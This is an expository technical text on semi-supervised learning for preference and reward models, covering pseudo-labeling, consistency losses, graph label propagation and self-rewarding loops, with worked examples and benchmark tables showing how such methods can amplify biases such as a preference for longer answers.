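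Hard labels can mislead even when the model's probabilities are accurate. If the model correctly gives A an 80 percent chance of winning in each of 100 pairs, A will win about 80 of them, but the pseudo-labels record 100 wins. Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, derives the bias this causes when researchers use such labels to estimate how group membership relates to an outcome. A stricter threshold can make the estimate worse, because fewer items remain and the bias does not necessarily shrink. The analysis doesn't cover classification accuracy.

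### What newer methods change

Thresholds remain the main defense against confirmation bias, according to *MTSSL* (2026). Recent methods mostly refine them, but some of the refinements do little for preference data. FlexMatch sets a separate threshold for each class, which helps when some classes are harder for the model than others. In a comparison, the two classes are just "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better". If the answers are in random order, an error in favor of longer answers affects both classes equally, so separate thresholds do little to correct it.

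*CoVar* (2026) also considers how a model spreads the remaining probability over the other classes. A prediction of 90 percent dog and 10 percent cat differs from one that spreads the last 10 percent over nine classes. With only two possible answers, all the remaining probability goes to the other one, so its spread adds no information.

A more promising approach is to judge pseudo-labels by something other than the model's own confidence. *SemiReward* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network to estimate how close a pseudo-label is to the true label. This network takes both the item and the proposed label as input, and at first it learns only from human-labeled data. The final models' pseudo-labels were about 3 percentage points more accurate than FlexMatch's. But the second network later trains partly on pseudo-labels it selected itself, and it can detect a length bias only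 if the human labels include enough conflict pairs.

Other methods try to correct doubtful pseudo-labels. In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), learned corrections alone failed to improve a method with adaptive thresholds and sometimes made it worse. Combining the corrections with better item selection gave the largest gains. *DualFete* (2025), which works on medical images, uses feedback between a teacher and a student model to interrupt the cycle of growing confidence.

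### A wrong judgment can be perfectly consistent

Consistency losses also let a model supply its own targets. In Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, a student network learns from labels and from a teacher network. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's:

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current student

with α at 0.999 for most of training. Both networks see the same image with different random distortions, and the student pays a penalty equal to the squared difference between their predictions. During each update the teacher stays fixed, so only the student moves to close the gap.

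This works very well when the distortions leave the right answer unchanged. With 250 labeled photographs of house numbers, the error fell from 27.8 percent to 4.4 percent. Averaging smooths out mistakes that come and go between updates, but it doesn't remove a mistake the student makes throughout, because every version being averaged contains it.

Suppose the student and teacher networks both give a long, inaccurate answer a 90 percent chance of winning. The penalty for inconsistency is zero, as it would be if they both gave the accurate answer that chance. If a human label then moves the student to 60 percent, the penalty rises to 0.09 and pulls the student back toward the teacher. Tarvainen and Valpola warn that if the teacher's targets have too much weight, the penalty for inconsistency outweighs the penalty for misclassification, and the model stops learning anything new.

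FixMatch combines a consistency loss with pseudo-labels. The model first predicts the class of a lightly altered image, one flipped or shifted slightly. If its confidence is at least 95 percent, that class becomes a fixed label, and the model trains to predict it for a heavily distorted version of the same image. With 40 labels on CIFAR-10, the error rate was 11 percent, compared with 65 percent when training on the labels alone. The difference between light and heavy alteration was essential, because when Sohn and colleagues used light alterations for both steps, accuracy peaked at 45 percent and then fell to 12 percent.

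The same procedure, if applied to answers, could spread a length bias to pairs where length no longer differs. In the earlier example about whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, suppose the model confidently prefers the long, wrong paragraph to "No, Canberra is" after a light change of wording. If the heavy alteration then cuts the paragraph to one short sentence, the pseudo-label stays the same, so the model trains to prefer the false claim even without its extra length.

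### Which groups gain and which lose

Because pseudo-labels are most accurate where the model is already good, unlabeled data can help some groups and harm others. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, measure this with a benefit ratio:

(accuracy with unlabeled data − accuracy with labels only) / (accuracy if everything had labels − accuracy with labels only)

A ratio of 1 means the unlabeled data improved accuracy as much as labeling all of it would have, and a negative ratio means it reduced accuracy. If a group's accuracy is 60 percent with only the original labels, 80 percent with all the data labeled, and 55 percent with pseudo-labels, its ratio is −0.25.

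Zhu and colleagues prove an upper limit on a group's error when a model trains on labeled data, labels the rest itself and retrains once. The limit's main term is the group's original error rate times the unlabeled share of the data. If 99 percent of the data is unlabeled, that term is about 5 percent for a group that started with 5 percent error and about 40 percent for a group that started with 40 percent. More data reduces another term, which reflects chance variation, but barely changes the main one.

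Experiments showed the same pattern. With 150 labels on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell in two of the ten classes under one popular method and in four under another. The team also trained models to detect toxic comments and grouped the comments by toxicity and the race they mentioned. With 400 labels, the ratio for non-toxic comments was 0.29 when they mentioned white people, −0.08 when they mentioned Black people and −0.14 when they mentioned Latino people.

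Giving the groups equal weight in both the labeled and unlabeled data left one negative ratio, now for non-toxic comments that mentioned white people. Since the group with the negative ratio changed, some of these differences may be due to chance. With 800 labels and equal weights, all eight ratios were positive, from 0.04 to 0.25.

Zhu and colleagues found that some classes with low initial accuracy improved with unlabeled data, perhaps because methods that relabel the data repeatedly can correct some early errors. But when a group's accuracy falls, the group may be too small for the drop to show in the average. In the example of the 1,000 pairs, the retrained model is right on 90 percent of the labeled pairs but wrong on every pair in which the accurate answer is shorter.

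## What goes wrong when a few labels are spread to similar items?

Label propagation spreads human labels to unlabeled items, on the assumption that similar items deserve similar labels. Unlike self-training, which trains a model on its own guesses, it has no early guesses to reinforce. But the result depends on how the developer measures similarity and on how many unlabeled items lie between the labeled ones.

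### Scores as averages of neighbors

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, treat every item, labeled or not, as a node in a graph. The edge between items *i* and *j* has a weight *w*ᵢⱼ, which is close to 1 for very similar items and close to 0 for very different ones. For text, the similarity could come from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a passage. Each item also gets a score *f* between 0 and 1. Labeled items keep the label a person gave them, and the remaining scores are those that minimize

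E(*f*) = ½ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ (*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ)²

The method heavily penalizes large differences between the scores of similar items. When the total penalty is at its minimum, each unlabeled item's score is the weighted average of its neighbors' scores, so a computer can find the scores by averaging repeatedly.

Suppose four answers form a chain with edges of weight 1. A person has labeled the first one good (1) and the last one bad (0). If the two in the middle have scores *a* and *b*, then

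*a* = (1 + *b*) / 2 and *b* = (*a* + 0) / 2

which gives *a* = 2/3 and *b* = 1/3. Starting from zero and updating *a* before *b*, the first round of averaging gives 1/2 and 1/4, the second gives 5/8 and 5/16, and later rounds approach the solution. The scores are also probabilities. A walker who starts at the second answer and steps to a random neighbor each time has a 2/3 chance of reaching the good end before the bad one.

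If the middle edge has a weight of 0.1, the scores become 11/12 and 1/12. Unlabeled items can help in this way because a gap between two groups shows where the label should change. In an example from Zhu and colleagues' paper with two spirals, two labels and 184 unlabeled points, label propagation followed the spirals, which a rule based on the nearest labeled points would not have done.

### When neighbors outweigh a label

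The method so far never contradicts a person about an item that the person judged. Many versions drop this guarantee, because labels can be wrong. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2006), in *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion*, show that several graph methods minimize the same kind of quadratic cost. A typical form is

μ Σ (*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ (*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ)²

where the first sum covers the labeled items, with labels *y*ᵢ, and the second counts each edge once. The second sum works like a consistency loss between neighbors.

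Consider again the 100 comparisons in which people always chose the accurate answer, which was the longer one in 90 pairs and the shorter one in ten. Each node is now a pair, with a label of 1 if the person chose the shorter answer and 0 if the person chose the longer one. If the graph connects pairs mainly by how much their answers differ in length, one of the ten conflict pairs could easily have nine neighbors that all score 0. With *k* such neighbors, held at 0 and connected by edges of weight 1, the cost for the conflict pair is

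μ(*f* − 1)² + *kf*²

and the lowest cost is at *f* = μ / (μ + *k*). For μ = 1 and *k* = 9, the score is 0.1. The method now strongly favors the longer answer in the very pair where a person chose the shorter one. Had the person chosen the longer answer, the score would have been 0, so the method favors it either way. This is an override. If nine people had judged the pair and all chosen the shorter answer, counting each judgment separately would raise μ to 9 and the score only to one half.

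Unlabeled neighbors can also have this effect. Suppose each one connects the conflict pair to the same distant pair, whose label the developer holds fixed at 0. The conflict pair scores 0.67 with one such neighbor and 0.18 with nine, although the human labels are the same in both cases.

### More unlabeled items, flatter scores

Holding the labels fixed does not solve the problem if there are too few of them. *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian* (Nadler, Srebro and Zhou, 2009) shows that, in two or more dimensions, if the number of unlabeled points grows without limit while the number of labels stays the same, the solution approaches the same score for almost every point, with a narrow spike at each label.

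The reason is that narrow spikes cost very little. A spike of height 1 and radius *r* has a slope of about 1/*r*. The cost squares the slope and adds it up over the volume of the spike, which is proportional to *r*^*d* in *d* dimensions, so the total is proportional to

*r*^(*d* − 2)

In three dimensions, making a spike ten times narrower cuts its smoothness penalty to a tenth. On a line, it makes the penalty ten times larger, which favors a gradual change between labels. Two dimensions are the borderline case, but Nadler and colleagues found a spike shape whose smoothness penalty shrinks to zero there too. As unlabeled points fill the space, ever narrower spikes become possible. The solution with the lowest smoothness penalty then matches each label with a spike and gives everything else the same score. The version with μ has the same problem, because a spike matches its label exactly and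 so adds no penalty for label mismatch.

The random walk gives another way to see this. Among a huge number of unlabeled items, the walker wanders for so long before reaching a label that the starting point hardly matters. Every unlabeled item then scores about

Σ *d*ⱼ*y*ⱼ / Σ *d*ⱼ

where the sums cover the labeled items and *d*ⱼ is the total weight of the edges at item *j*. Suppose one answer labeled good has edges with a total weight of 12 and one labeled bad has edges with a total of 8. Nearly every other answer scores about 0.6 and counts as good, even those most similar to the bad one. The result depends on how many close neighbors the two labeled answers happen to have.

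Calder and Slepčev (2018), in *Properly-Weighted Graph Laplacian for Semi-Supervised Learning*, show an example with 100,000 random points in a square. The middle of the left side is labeled 0 and the middle of the right side is labeled 1. The scores are almost constant, with a spike at each label, instead of rising steadily from left to right as one would expect.

The nearly flat scores still contain information. Nadler and colleagues drew 3,000 points from two clusters and labeled two in each. A cutoff halfway between the two label values misclassified 45 percent of the points, but a better cutoff gave sensible results. *Poisson Learning* (Calder, Cook and colleagues, 2020) found the same on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. With one label per digit, accuracy was about 16 percent. Subtracting the constant from the scores before choosing the class raised it to 85.9 percent.

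A cutoff is enough to sort items into classes, but a reward model also needs meaningful gaps between scores. Nadler and colleagues point out that very flat scores give no useful measure of confidence.

### How many labels are enough

Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe (2020), in *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates*, work out when the failure sets in. Let β be the share of items with labels and ε the distance within which the graph connects two items. If β is much smaller than ε², the scores become nearly constant. If β is much larger than ε², the method works, with an error of roughly ε/√β. (Bozorgnia (2024), in *Improved Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning Schemes*, gives the two conditions the wrong way round.)

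In a square with sides of length 1, a connection distance ε of 0.05 gives ε² = 0.0025. Ignoring constant factors, 100,000 points would need more than about 250 labels, so two are far too few. The change is gradual, however. In an example with 10, 100 and 1,000 labels among 100,000 points, spikes remained even after the scores were no longer constant.

Collecting more unlabeled items allows a shorter connection distance ε, but this helps little in high dimensions. For *n* items in *d* dimensions, the graph stays connected only if ε is above roughly (log *n* / *n*)^(1/*d*). The number of labels needed, *n*ε², therefore grows at least about as fast as *n*^(1 − 2/*d*). In ten dimensions, ten times as many items require more than six times as many labels.

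These results assume that the points fill a region without gaps. Data with well-separated clusters can need far fewer labels, because a random walk tends to reach a label before leaving its cluster. On MNIST, ordinary label propagation reached about 95 percent accuracy with 16 labels per digit, which is 0.23 percent of the images.

### Repairs and their costs

One fix is *p*-Laplacian regularization, which raises the differences between neighbors to a higher power *p* instead of squaring them. The penalty for a spike of radius *r* in *d* dimensions is then proportional to *r*^(*d* − *p*), so narrower spikes get a larger penalty when *p* is greater than *d*. Flores Rios, Calder and Lerman (2019), in *Algorithms for ℓp-Based Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs*, repeated the experiment with two labels and 100,000 unlabeled points, and the surface became smoother as *p* increased.

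But simple averaging no longer finds the solution, and the methods that do are slower and harder to run on large graphs. The developer also needs to know *d*, the number of dimensions in which the data vary. That number is usually unknown and can be much smaller than the length of an embedding.

Labels can lose their influence even when *p* is greater than the dimension *d*. *Analysis of p-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Slepčev and Thorpe, 2017) proves that this happens if *n*ε^*p* grows without limit as the number of points *n* increases, where ε is the distance within which points are connected. So ε has to be well below *n*^(−1/*p*) but large enough to keep the graph connected. With 100,000 points in three dimensions and *p* = 4, ignoring constants, ε would have to be well above 0.049 and well below 0.056, which is impossible. Increasing *p* to 6 raises the upper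 limit to 0.147.

A very large *p* has the opposite drawback. *Consistency of Lipschitz Learning with Infinite Unlabeled Data and Finite Labeled Data* (Calder, 2017) shows that with the standard edge weights, the solution for infinite *p* depends only on the labels, not on where the unlabeled points are concentrated. That removes the reason for using unlabeled data. Giving edges in dense regions more weight makes the solution depend on where the points are concentrated again.

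Another repair keeps the squared differences but gives more weight to edges near labels. Shi, Osher and Zhu multiplied the weight of edges that touch a labeled item by the ratio of unlabeled to labeled items. Calder and Slepčev prove that this still fails with enough unlabeled data, because the heavier edges cover a smaller and smaller area. They instead increase the weights throughout a neighborhood of each label, in proportion to (distance to the label)^(−α), with α greater than *d* − 2. This is about as easy to compute as ordinary label propagation, but it also requires knowing *d*, and it increases the influence of every label, including any that are wrong.

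Calder, Cook and colleagues propose Poisson learning, which treats each labeled item as a source or sink of strength *y* − *ȳ*, where *ȳ* is the average label, instead of fixing the item's score. In the chain of four answers, the good end is a source of +0.5 and the bad end is a sink of −0.5. The resulting scores are 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75, so zero is the natural cutoff. The large constant disappears because the strengths add up to zero.

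The table shows average accuracy in percent over 100 random choices of labeled images in the *Poisson Learning* experiments. The other data set is CIFAR-10, the small photographs from the self-training experiments. Both data sets have ten classes, so guessing would give about 10 percent.

| Method | MNIST, 1 label per class | MNIST, 5 labels | CIFAR-10, 1 label | CIFAR-10, 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
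| Label propagation | 16.1 | 69.5 | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| Nearest labeled image | 55.8 | 74.1 | 31.4 | 40.3 |
| Heavier edges at labels | 55.8 | 94.6 | 16.6 | 44.0 |
| *p*-Laplacian | 72.3 | 91.9 | 26.0 | 49.7 |
| Poisson learning | 90.2 | 95.3 | 40.7 | 53.8 |

With one label per class, ordinary label propagation did far worse than copying the label of the nearest labeled image. Poisson learning did best of these five methods, and it took about eight seconds on a laptop once the graph was built. Its advantage is limited to small numbers of labels. On pictures of clothing with 160 labels per class, ordinary label propagation was the most accurate, at 82.3 percent.

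Poisson learning also removes the guarantee that labeled items keep their labels. Suppose people labeled nine answers good and one bad. Each good answer is then a source of 0.1, and the bad one is a sink of −0.9. A good answer whose only neighbor is the bad one scores just 0.1 more than that neighbor, so its score can easily be negative. The method would then classify it as bad, despite its human label.

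### Wrong edges, wrong labels or too few labels

None of these repairs corrects a graph that connects the wrong items. Poisson learning labeled 90.2 percent of the digits correctly but only 40.7 percent of the photographs. Both graphs connected each image to its ten nearest neighbors, using features that a network had learned without labels. Those features probably grouped the images by class much better for digits than for photographs.

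Zhu and colleagues warned in 2003 that the graph is often poorly estimated and may not reflect the classifier's purpose. For example, a good label on "The capital is Canberra" would probably spread to "The capital is Sydney". More unlabeled answers won't separate the two, and labeling the second corrects only that answer and those near it. Better features might help, but choosing them requires human labels or other evidence of what people care about. Zhu and colleagues instead suggested adjusting the similarity measure until the unlabeled scores are as close to 0 or 1 as possible. Like entropy minimization, this rewards confident scores, which a graph based on length could also produce.

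A wrong label causes a different error. If the first answer in the chain was bad but the labeler marked it good by mistake, the middle answers score 2/3 and 1/3 when both should score 0. Zhu and colleagues assumed that labels are correct. For cases where they might not be, they suggested attaching an extra node to each labeled item and moving the label to that node, so that the item's neighbors can influence it too. Giving the edge to the extra node a weight of μ produces exactly the μ / (μ + *k*) formula. The formula doesn't distinguish a slip from a deliberate but unusual judgment, so a smaller μ corrects more mistakes but also overrides more deliberate judgments. Asking several people to judge the same item would help tell the two apart.

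Too few labels can cause errors even when every edge and label is right. The typical sign is nearly identical scores for almost all unlabeled items, with sharp changes next to the labeled ones. In that case, more labels or one of the repairs should help. If the scores are well spread out but disagree with held-out human labels, wrong edges or labels are the more likely cause.

### Little evidence from preference data

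Published examples of label propagation on human preferences are hard to find. The experiments above used images and simulated points, so their implications for reward models are predictions. In *Reassuring and Troubling Views on Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning*, a talk summary, Bengio doubted that graph methods generalize well when data vary in many dimensions, as embeddings of answers may well do.

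Some work on preferences uses similarity in other ways. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) creates additional preference data in a language model's embedding space, which avoids having to write and label new answers. *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a reward model for agents that act in an environment. One loss term makes the distance between the embeddings of two situations reflect how many actions separate them. Human judgments about one situation can then affect the scores of nearby situations, but the method doesn't spread labels through a graph. The reward models that He and colleagues trained on their own confident predictions don't compare items with their neighbors.

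The tools for a direct test exist. *GLL* (2024) builds graph-based label spreading into a neural network as a layer, so a network could learn its features and spread labels at the same time. Choosing a cutoff would be easier for comparisons. If the two answers appear in random order, the first one wins about half the time, so a developer can place the cutoff at the middle of the scores even when the scores are nearly identical.

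Measuring the similarity of two comparisons would be harder. A natural choice is to represent each comparison by subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's, because swapping the answers then reverses the sign of the result, just as it reverses the label. But if length accounts for much of the difference, pairs in which the longer answer comes first will be neighbors regardless of which answer is accurate. Before spreading labels, a developer could check how often people made the same choice in neighboring pairs, and separately check the pairs in which the accurate answer is shorter.

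## What happens to human preferences when a reward model trains on its own labels?

Researchers have hardly tested label propagation on preference data, but they have tried self-training several times, and scores on standard benchmarks usually went up. Higher scores don't necessarily mean closer agreement with the people who gave the original labels, because most of these benchmarks use different labels or a language model as the judge.

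### Reward models that label their own pairs

An early case is semi-supervised reward modeling (SSRM), in which He and colleagues retrained a model on its own predictions wherever it gave them a probability of at least 0.8. They tested it on three models. For Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, with about 2 and 8 billion parameters, they combined eight public collections into 700,000 comparisons. They gave Gemma a quarter of the labels (175,000) and Llama a sixteenth (43,750) to start with, and hid the rest. PairRM, a much smaller model that other researchers had already trained to compare answers, got no new labels.

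Each of the three rounds restarted from the original model, so a mistake could pass to the next round only through the pseudo-labels. By the last round, pseudo-labels made up 56.5 percent of Gemma's training data, 88 percent of Llama's and all of PairRM's.

He and colleagues measured the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the better answer higher, so random guessing gives about 50. The average covers four categories, including Chat Hard.

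| Model and score | Before training | Some labels | Plus pseudo-labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, average | 48.3 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama3-8B, average | 52.0 | 68.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| PairRM, average | 58.0 | – | 70.1 | – |
| Gemma-2B, Chat Hard | 50.0 | 36.0 | 35.7 | 37.5 |
| Llama3-8B, Chat Hard | 53.3 | 40.8 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| PairRM, Chat Hard | 53.3 | – | 43.0 | – |

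On average scores, the pseudo-labels produced most of the improvement that the hidden labels would have. The benefit ratio from the earlier study of which groups gain is 0.76 for Gemma and 0.88 for Llama. Llama's gain looks large partly because He and colleagues deliberately started it with few labels. With a quarter of the labels and no pseudo-labels, it already scored 83.7, which left little room for improvement. Judging by that run, about 308,000 pseudo-labels had roughly the same effect as 131,000 additional labels, or a little over two pseudo-labels for each real one.

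He and colleagues also checked whether Gemma had just become more confident in its mistakes. After self-training, it gave higher probabilities to the correct labels, and its probabilities matched its actual accuracy more closely. This is good evidence against general overconfidence, but the check could miss errors in a small group of pairs. In the earlier example, the accurate answer is the longer one in 90 percent of pairs. If a model always gave the longer answer a 90 percent chance, its probabilities would match its accuracy perfectly, but it would still be wrong on every pair where the accurate answer is shorter.

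### A loss that the average hides

RewardBench's Chat Hard category comes closest to testing those conflict pairs. According to He and colleagues, it favors simpler answers, while the ordinary Chat category favors longer ones.

Gemma's score on Chat Hard fell from 50.0 to 36.0 while it was learning from real labels, before it had produced any pseudo-labels. Training on all the real labels gave a similar score, 37.5, so pseudo-labels didn't cause the drop. He and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the capacity to do well in both chat categories.

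Llama's Chat Hard score also fell at first, to 40.8, but self-training raised it to 59.2. A model that was wrong on most Chat Hard pairs therefore produced pseudo-labels that trained its successor to get most of them right. The 0.8 threshold may have removed many of the wrong predictions, and the larger pool may have included useful comparisons that the first 43,750 lacked. Training on a quarter of the real labels gave the same score.

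PairRM is the worrying case because its Chat Hard score fell from 53.3 to 43.0 without any new labels, even as its average rose by 12.1 points. Nearly all of that rise came from Safety, where its score went from 39.8 to 88.9, since the changes in the other three categories almost cancel out. PairRM gained only 1.3 points on Chat, so a trade-off between the two chat categories doesn't explain the 10.3-point drop on Chat Hard well.

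Self-training on new text must have caused PairRM's drop, but training on real labels for the same text might have caused one too, as it did for Gemma. He and colleagues did not train PairRM on real labels for comparison. Some of what PairRM lost may have originally come from human judgments. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) put PairRM's original training data at about 500,000 comparisons, and about two thirds of those come from two collections of human choices.

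### Judging one answer at a time

SSRM needs pairs of answers. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, remove that requirement with a method called SSPO, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. It gives pseudo-labels to single answers, so it can use existing collections of example conversations. It also trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. The reward for answer *y* to prompt *x* is

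r(*x*, *y*) = (β / |*y*|) · log π(*y* | *x*)

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the language model gives to the answer, |*y*| is its length in tokens and β is a constant. An answer gets a high reward if its tokens are, on average, likely under the model.

On labeled pairs, SSPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss with an added margin. It also estimates the threshold δ that best separates the rewards of labeled winners from those of labeled losers, and updates it throughout training. An unlabeled answer counts as a winner if its reward r is above δ and as a loser if r is below δ. Training pushes a winner's reward up in proportion to 1 − σ(r − δ) and a loser's down in proportion to σ(r − δ).

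Both pushes are strongest at the threshold, where the pseudo-label is least certain. An answer 0.1 above the threshold gets a push of 0.48, while an answer 3 points above gets only 0.05. SSRM would have excluded the first answer for low confidence, but SSPO keeps every answer.

Lee and colleagues prove that if the average rewards of the labeled winners and labeled losers are far enough apart, then with high probability some threshold separates all the winners from all the losers. This condition is demanding, since with 611 labeled pairs, equal spread in both groups and a 95 percent guarantee, the averages have to be about nine standard deviations apart. The proof covers only labeled answers, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the unlabeled answers above the threshold.

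SSPO uses the same threshold for every prompt, so the problem of comparing scores across prompts comes up again. A poor answer made of common phrases could get a higher reward than a good answer full of rare technical terms, and SSPO would then label the poor answer a winner and the good one a loser.

### How much weight the labels keep

SSPO starts with all the weight on the labeled pairs and gradually shifts it to the pseudo-labels:

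total loss = γ × label loss + (1 − γ) × pseudo-label loss

γ = max(*n*_L / (*n*_L + *n*_U), e^(−*kt*))

Here *n*_L and *n*_U are the numbers of labeled pairs and unlabeled answers, *t* is the training step and *k* is the decay rate. In the smallest experiment, with 611 labeled pairs and 20,786 unlabeled answers, the weight on the labels can fall to 2.9 percent.

Whether it falls that far depends on the decay rate and the length of training. With 64 items per update, one pass through the data in that experiment takes about 334 updates. If *t* counts updates, the weights at the end of training are:

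| Model | Labeled pairs | Decay rate | Updates | Final label weight | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 611 | 0.005 | 669 | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral | 611 | 0.001 | 669 | 51% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3 | 611 | 0.005 | 334 | 19% | 2.9% |
| Phi-2 | 6,113 | 0.01 | 420 | 23% | 23% |
| Mistral | 6,113 | 0.001 | 420 | 66% | 23% |
| Llama 3 | 6,113 | 0.01 | 841 | 23% | 23% |

On this reading, none of the runs with 611 pairs reaches the minimum, although Phi-2 comes close. But each update combines eight smaller batches. If *t* counts those batches instead, every run reaches its minimum, and Mistral does so about two thirds of the way through its run with 611 pairs. Lee and colleagues write that the pseudo-label loss "ultimately dominates" in that run, which fits the second reading better. However, the pseudo-label loss could also dominate with a label weight of 51 percent if the loss on the labeled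 pairs had become very small.

The schedule itself made little difference. With 611 pairs, Mistral scored 26.7 on the main benchmark with the changing weight and 26.0 with a fixed weight of 0.5. With 6,113 pairs, lowering the fixed weight on the labels from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the score from 29.3 to 27.5.

### What the pseudo-labels add

The main benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 instructions. For each one, a version of GPT-4 acts as the judge and compares the trained model's answer with an answer by GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate is the percentage of comparisons the trained model wins, adjusted statistically for the judge's tendency to favor longer answers.

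With 611 labeled pairs, Mistral reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.7 percent with SSPO and 18.2 percent with the best of six competing methods. With ten times as many pairs, the rates were 30.0 and 19.1 percent. SSPO had no advantage for Llama 3 with the smaller set of labels, scoring 14.8 percent to SSRM's 14.9. It also had no advantage for Mistral on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations from 0 to 10. Mistral got 7.7 with both SSPO and the closest competing method.

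Another experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that most of Mistral's gain did not come from sorting answers into winners and losers. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on labeled comparisons without a separate reward model. The model scored 17.0 percent when trained with DPO on the 611 pairs alone. It scored 26.5 percent, 0.2 points below SSPO, when they also trained it to imitate all 20,786 unlabeled answers, good or bad. A similar combination that used SSPO's reward formula scored 25.1 percent. Without a run that only imitates the unlabeled answers, it is hard to know how much the 611 pairs contributed.

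Lee and colleagues' examples also look like imitation. Asked how to sew on a button, the SSPO model wrote numbered steps much like those in an unlabeled answer on the subject, whereas a competing model wrote two vague sentences. Most people would probably prefer the steps, but the model could have learned the format without learning anything about what people prefer. Format also does not guarantee accuracy. In an answer that Lee and colleagues praise for its factual accuracy, the SSPO model gave the African swallow the scientific name of the European one.

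### When half the labels are wrong

Lee and colleagues also ran a small test with an artificial preference. Each prompt contains ten random words, and the shortest word counts as better than the longest. They trained GPT-2-small, an early language model, on 10, 50 or 100 labeled pairs, and SSPO also used 1,000 unlabeled examples. In some runs they swapped the winner and loser in a share of the labeled pairs. Test accuracy was:

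| Labels swapped | Method | 10 pairs | 50 pairs | 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DPO | 0.743 | 0.777 | 0.846 |
| None | SSPO | 0.841 | 0.879 | 0.960 |
| 30% | SSPO | 0.698 | 0.739 | 0.733 |
| 50% | DPO | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.554 |
| 50% | SSPO | 0.757 | 0.656 | 0.563 |

When half the labels are wrong, they fit "the longest word wins" and "the shortest word wins" equally well, so a method that learned only from them should be right about half the time. SSPO was right 75.7 percent of the time with ten pairs, and its accuracy fell toward one half as the number of these uninformative labels grew. Lee and colleagues present these results as evidence that SSPO is robust to wrong labels, but the same model trained on ten pairs would have been right only 24.3 percent of the time if the test had used the opposite rule.

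This suggests that much of the accuracy came from the unlabeled examples or the starting model, and that the labels mainly reduced it. In this test, that source happened to favor the right answer. Xu and colleagues' method for learning one person's taste also kept its lead when half its labels were wrong.

There are other possible explanations. With so few labels, the five correct pairs may have been clearer examples than the five swapped ones. Lee and colleagues also tuned the settings separately for each number of labels, with two settings for SSPO and one for DPO, and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. If the validation labels were correct, choosing this way could have favored the right rule.

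Chance probably played a large part too. With ten pairs, SSPO did worse when 30 percent of the labels were wrong than when half were, which is hard to explain as a real effect. A better test would repeat the experiment many times, with the opposite rule in half the runs. SSPO would be overriding the labels if it still favored short words when the correct labels favored long ones.

### Language models that grade their own answers

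SSPO learns from a fixed collection of answers, but in other methods the language model writes the answers and then judges them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues prompted Llama 2 70B to grade its own answers, then used DPO to train it on the resulting preferences. After three rounds, the model ranked above GPT-4 0613 and Claude 2 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and had become better at judging answers. However, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly on mathematics.

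Kim and colleagues' method, Spread Preference Annotation (SPA), starts with 2,000 labeled comparisons, 3.3 percent of a larger collection. After training on these with DPO, the model writes two answers to each new prompt. It labels as preferred the answer whose probability has risen more relative to the starting model. In the next round, the model trains on these labels, with softer labels for the least certain tenth. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 15.4 percent, compared with 9.0 percent after training on the 2,000 labels alone and 11.8 percent for a similar model trained on the full set of labels.

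Starting with more preference labels clearly improved SPA's results. After two rounds, it scored 10.4 percent when it started with 0.8 percent of the labels and 18.5 percent when it started with 10 percent. Even with no preference labels, SPA raised the length-controlled win rate of an instruction-following model from 10.1 to 11.6 percent.

SPA also made answers much longer. They averaged 901 characters before preference training, 1,802 after training on the 2,000 labels and 2,749 after two rounds of SPA. The model trained on the full set of labels averaged only 1,552. SPA's answers grew this long even though Kim and colleagues limited the answers in the self-training data to about 900 characters. Penalizing length when the model chose between answers lowered the average to 2,448 characters, but it also lowered the length-controlled win rate from 16.2 to 14.5 percent.

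Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, explain why such a loop settles down even if its labels are wrong. They divide it into two steps that reduce the same loss. The first holds the model fixed and chooses the labels with the lowest loss, which are always the ones the model already favors. The second trains the model on those labels. Neither step can raise the loss, so the loss converges. The same argument would apply to a model that started with the opposite preferences.

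For models with about 7 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues note that the gains can fade after several rounds, and they suspect accumulated bias is the cause. To counter this, they compare the current model's ranking of the answers with the previous version's. If the rankings match 80 percent of the time, the preferred answer gets a label of 0.8 instead of 1, which limits how confident the model can become. This helps when the rankings differ on answers of similar quality, but if both versions make the same error, their rankings mostly match and the labels stay close to 1.

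*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies an even simpler loop, in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the current model. Training amplifies the model's existing preferences. If the next model can match the rewards exactly, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old one raised to the power 1 + 1/β, where β controls how far the model may move in one round. With β = 1 and two possible answers, an initial probability of 60 percent becomes 69, 84 and then 96 percent over three rounds. This is useful if the likelier answer is usually better, but the loop has no way to check that.

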